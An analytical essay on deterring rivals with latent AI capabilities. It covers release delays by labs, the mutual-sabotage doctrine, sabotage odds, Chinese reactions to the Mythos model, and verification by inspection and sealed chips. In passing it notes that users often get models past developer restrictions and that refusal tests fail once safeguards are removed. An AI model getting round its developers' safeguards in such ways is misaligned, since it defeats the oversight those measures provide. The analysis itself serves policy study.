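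Foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that make trampling impossible, work poorly for a latent holder. Examples include building AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or reliably refuses to use them. Such steps face serious technical problems even for Patell and Guest's purpose. Users often get models to do things that the developers tried to prevent. Rivals would have to confirm both that the known systems are harmless and that no secret ones exist. A harmless research model might still invent a weapon or help build a less restrained successor. A latent holder that solved all these problems would lose its deterrent, because its system could never attack.

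An "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked, suits a conditional promise better. But the weapon has to detect the attack, and the owner could fake one to unlock it, while the rival could hide a real one to keep it locked. A lock that only checks the weapon's location is simpler and harder to fool, but it suits a drone better than an agent that works through computer networks.

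Penalties can also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar rule for a latent AI capability would need someone to judge whether the holder had been provoked, and the two sides would probably disagree about that.

An assurance can also reveal a capability. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons to show restraint, rivals might conclude that it knew of new AI capabilities and speed up their own work. This risk matters less to a holder that wants rivals to know about its capability.

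### Companies that delayed a release

Companies have mostly shown restraint by holding models back. CSET's study compared two cases from the early competition over chatbots. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks when it released the model in March 2023, but CSET thought the rush after ChatGPT's earlier release had overshadowed this signal. Anthropic had delayed its chatbot, Claude, until after ChatGPT came out, and CSET found this more convincing because Anthropic gave up revenue. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

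Later events show that such a delay is weak evidence of future restraint. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, its high scores surprised people who believed the company had promised not to push the frontier, though others doubted it had made such a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. It withheld Mythos Preview in April and released a model of the same class nine weeks later. The first delay may have been sincere, but the company's circumstances and policies changed.

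The type of cost also matters. A company that withholds a model loses revenue every month until it releases it, so the cost that makes its restraint impressive also gives it a growing reason to release the model. A penalty for early release would instead give it a reason to keep withholding. Withholding has also become common, and the more companies do it, the less it reveals about any one company's intentions. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) points to a TIME article on how leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models.

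### The theory of mutual sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead, and gives each a probability:

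1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field (70 percent).
2. China would then sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the theory describes what will happen.

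The premise that China expects defeat depends on whether a small lead can become overwhelming. Peter Wildeford and Delaney object that the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country that fully automated AI research could leap far ahead, and that other states can't base their security on the hope that it won't. China's nuclear weapons are harder to reconcile with this premise, because even a superintelligence might fail to disable every warhead, and dozens could survive to retaliate. But the premise is about what China fears, and China might not trust its arsenal to survive.

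Even a frightened China might hesitate to attack. Its options range from cyberattacks on data centers to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and Delaney thinks each option is much less likely than those milder than it. China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up. AI also improves gradually, so there may never be a day when sabotage is clearly necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line, the point at which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. When David Abecassis objected that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, they answered that most projections give months or years. They add that vague red lines can also deter, since no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

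The premise that the United States would back down is the most doubtful. Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage can still steer a country toward safer methods, make it spend money on protection and expose its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. These are real benefits, but in giving this reply they half concede that the threat may not deter. Delaney gives a better answer, suggesting that China could offer to limit its own development in return, so that the United States would gain something by stopping.

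Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Delaney thinks promises could help a little but finds it hard to imagine one that would bind the United States after it had won. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, reports no consensus on what would keep the peace in a world with powerful AI.

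### Would a visible latent capability invite sabotage?

Patell and Guest's model assumes that a preventive war always succeeds. Sabotage may fail, which makes the rival more tolerant. If sabotage works with probability *q*, and a failed attempt costs the rival nothing extra, the rival holds back as long as

chance of unprovoked use ≤ *c* / (*q* × *V*).

With a loss of 100 from unprovoked use, the rival tolerates these risks:

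| Chance that sabotage works | If sabotage costs 20 | If sabotage costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | Any risk | 50% |

Suppose the rival thinks an able holder would deploy unprovoked with probability 0.4. Before the public test in the earlier example, the rival put the chance that the holder was able at 0.3, so the risk of unprovoked deployment was 12 percent. A pass raises that risk to 26 percent. If sabotage costs 20 and is sure to work, the test provokes an attack. If sabotage works only half the time, the rival still holds back. A cheap cyberattack with the same odds would have been worthwhile even before the test.

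A visible capability therefore invites sabotage while the rival can still stop it, and discourages sabotage once the system is finished and copies exist beyond the rival's reach. Countries with nuclear programs were likewise in most danger before their plants were running. But protecting a system can also alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and would treat a country as belligerent if it did so while refusing to negotiate.

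The holder's private use of the system also matters. A developer that keeps a model off the market but uses it to design the next one moves toward the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Keeping the model off the market would hardly reassure a rival that fears automated research. Such a rival would learn more from an audited limit on the computing power that AI-driven research may use.

### Chinese officials and Mythos

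Reports in August 2026 that Chinese officials feared Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon go back to a single Bloomberg article. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* repeats the article's opening, and outlets from Hong Kong to Ukraine retold the story, but none added evidence. Bloomberg relied on anonymous "people familiar with the matter". The retellings don't specify how many sources there were, whether they worked for the Chinese government or which officials were worried. They name a White House spokesperson, Liz Huston, but she spoke about extending the American lead and didn't confirm the Chinese fears.

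Some Chinese figures have expressed similar fears under their own names. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, had called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", though Zhou was selling a Chinese alternative. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is a more important witness. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen wrote in an official journal in September that Mythos and an OpenAI model were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The article confirms that a senior official saw a danger, but not the other details in Bloomberg's story. Government opinion may also have been divided. In May, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had heard that some officials played Mythos down and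 others seemed shaken.

Bloomberg's sources also said that officials questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access at a private meeting in Singapore. Unnamed American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Anthropic refused, which left China unable to judge the danger for itself.

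Anthropic also could not easily reassure China by promising its own restraint. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise from Anthropic would not bind the U.S. government, even though the government had banned federal agencies from using the company's tools, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

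China's reported response was cautious. According to Now Finance's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器*, Bloomberg's sources said Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers but was preparing sanctions and trade restrictions in case Washington moved first. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which also promise a communication channel for AI incidents. There is no public sign that fear of Mythos led to sabotage, though a successful covert attack might leave none.

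The channel would let a holder quickly explain an alarming event, though the explanation would still be cheap talk. Patell and Guest think regular contact can help with the type shift problem, because it gives each side repeated chances to notice a change in the other's aims.

### What could an observer check in two weeks?

Suppose a holder rehearses a deployment in front of witnesses and shows that it takes two weeks. If the holder later decides in secret to deploy, the rival has at most two weeks to find out and respond. The rival may have less time, because the holder could have rehearsed slowly deliberately. An assurance gives useful warning only if someone can check it within that time.

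| Promise | Can an observer check it within two weeks? |
|---|---|
| The system is not on sale | Yes, because customers would notice a release |
| The reserve chips are idle | Yes, if inspectors already have access, but only for chips they know about |
| Chips in another country's custody are still there | Yes, because the host can count them |
| The model refuses to attack without provocation | Only for the copy that the inspectors test |
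| The holder is not secretly attacking networks | Probably not |
| No hidden copies or data centers exist | No |
| The holder's leaders will not change their minds | No |

Observers can check hardware much more easily than software or intentions. A test of the model's refusals is no longer valid once the holder removes the safeguards. Even when a public law requires political approval for an attack, the approval itself may be secret. American law generally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts, but in extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight members of Congress. This requirement may restrain the president, but it gives foreign rivals no warning.

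Inspections also have to be frequent. Suppose the rival needs four days to respond, so inspectors must discover the deployment within its first ten days. If they make unannounced visits once a week on average, with an equal chance of a visit each day, they have a 79 percent chance of arriving in time. With one visit a month, the chance is 29 percent. Cameras and electronic seals on the reserve chips could report a change immediately.

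Seals would also let the holder keep its threat, because they give the rival notice without requiring anyone's permission to deploy. If the holder needed another country's permission, the rival could hope that the country would refuse. The holder can break a seal in seconds and still deploy in two weeks, and the rival can use the warning to back down. A holder that relies on surprise, for example to exploit a software flaw before the rival repairs it, would not accept this arrangement. The notice also gives the rival up to two weeks to attack the data center, so the holder has to be confident that its system would survive. If both sides have sealed reserves, each may rush to break its own seals when it sees the other do so.
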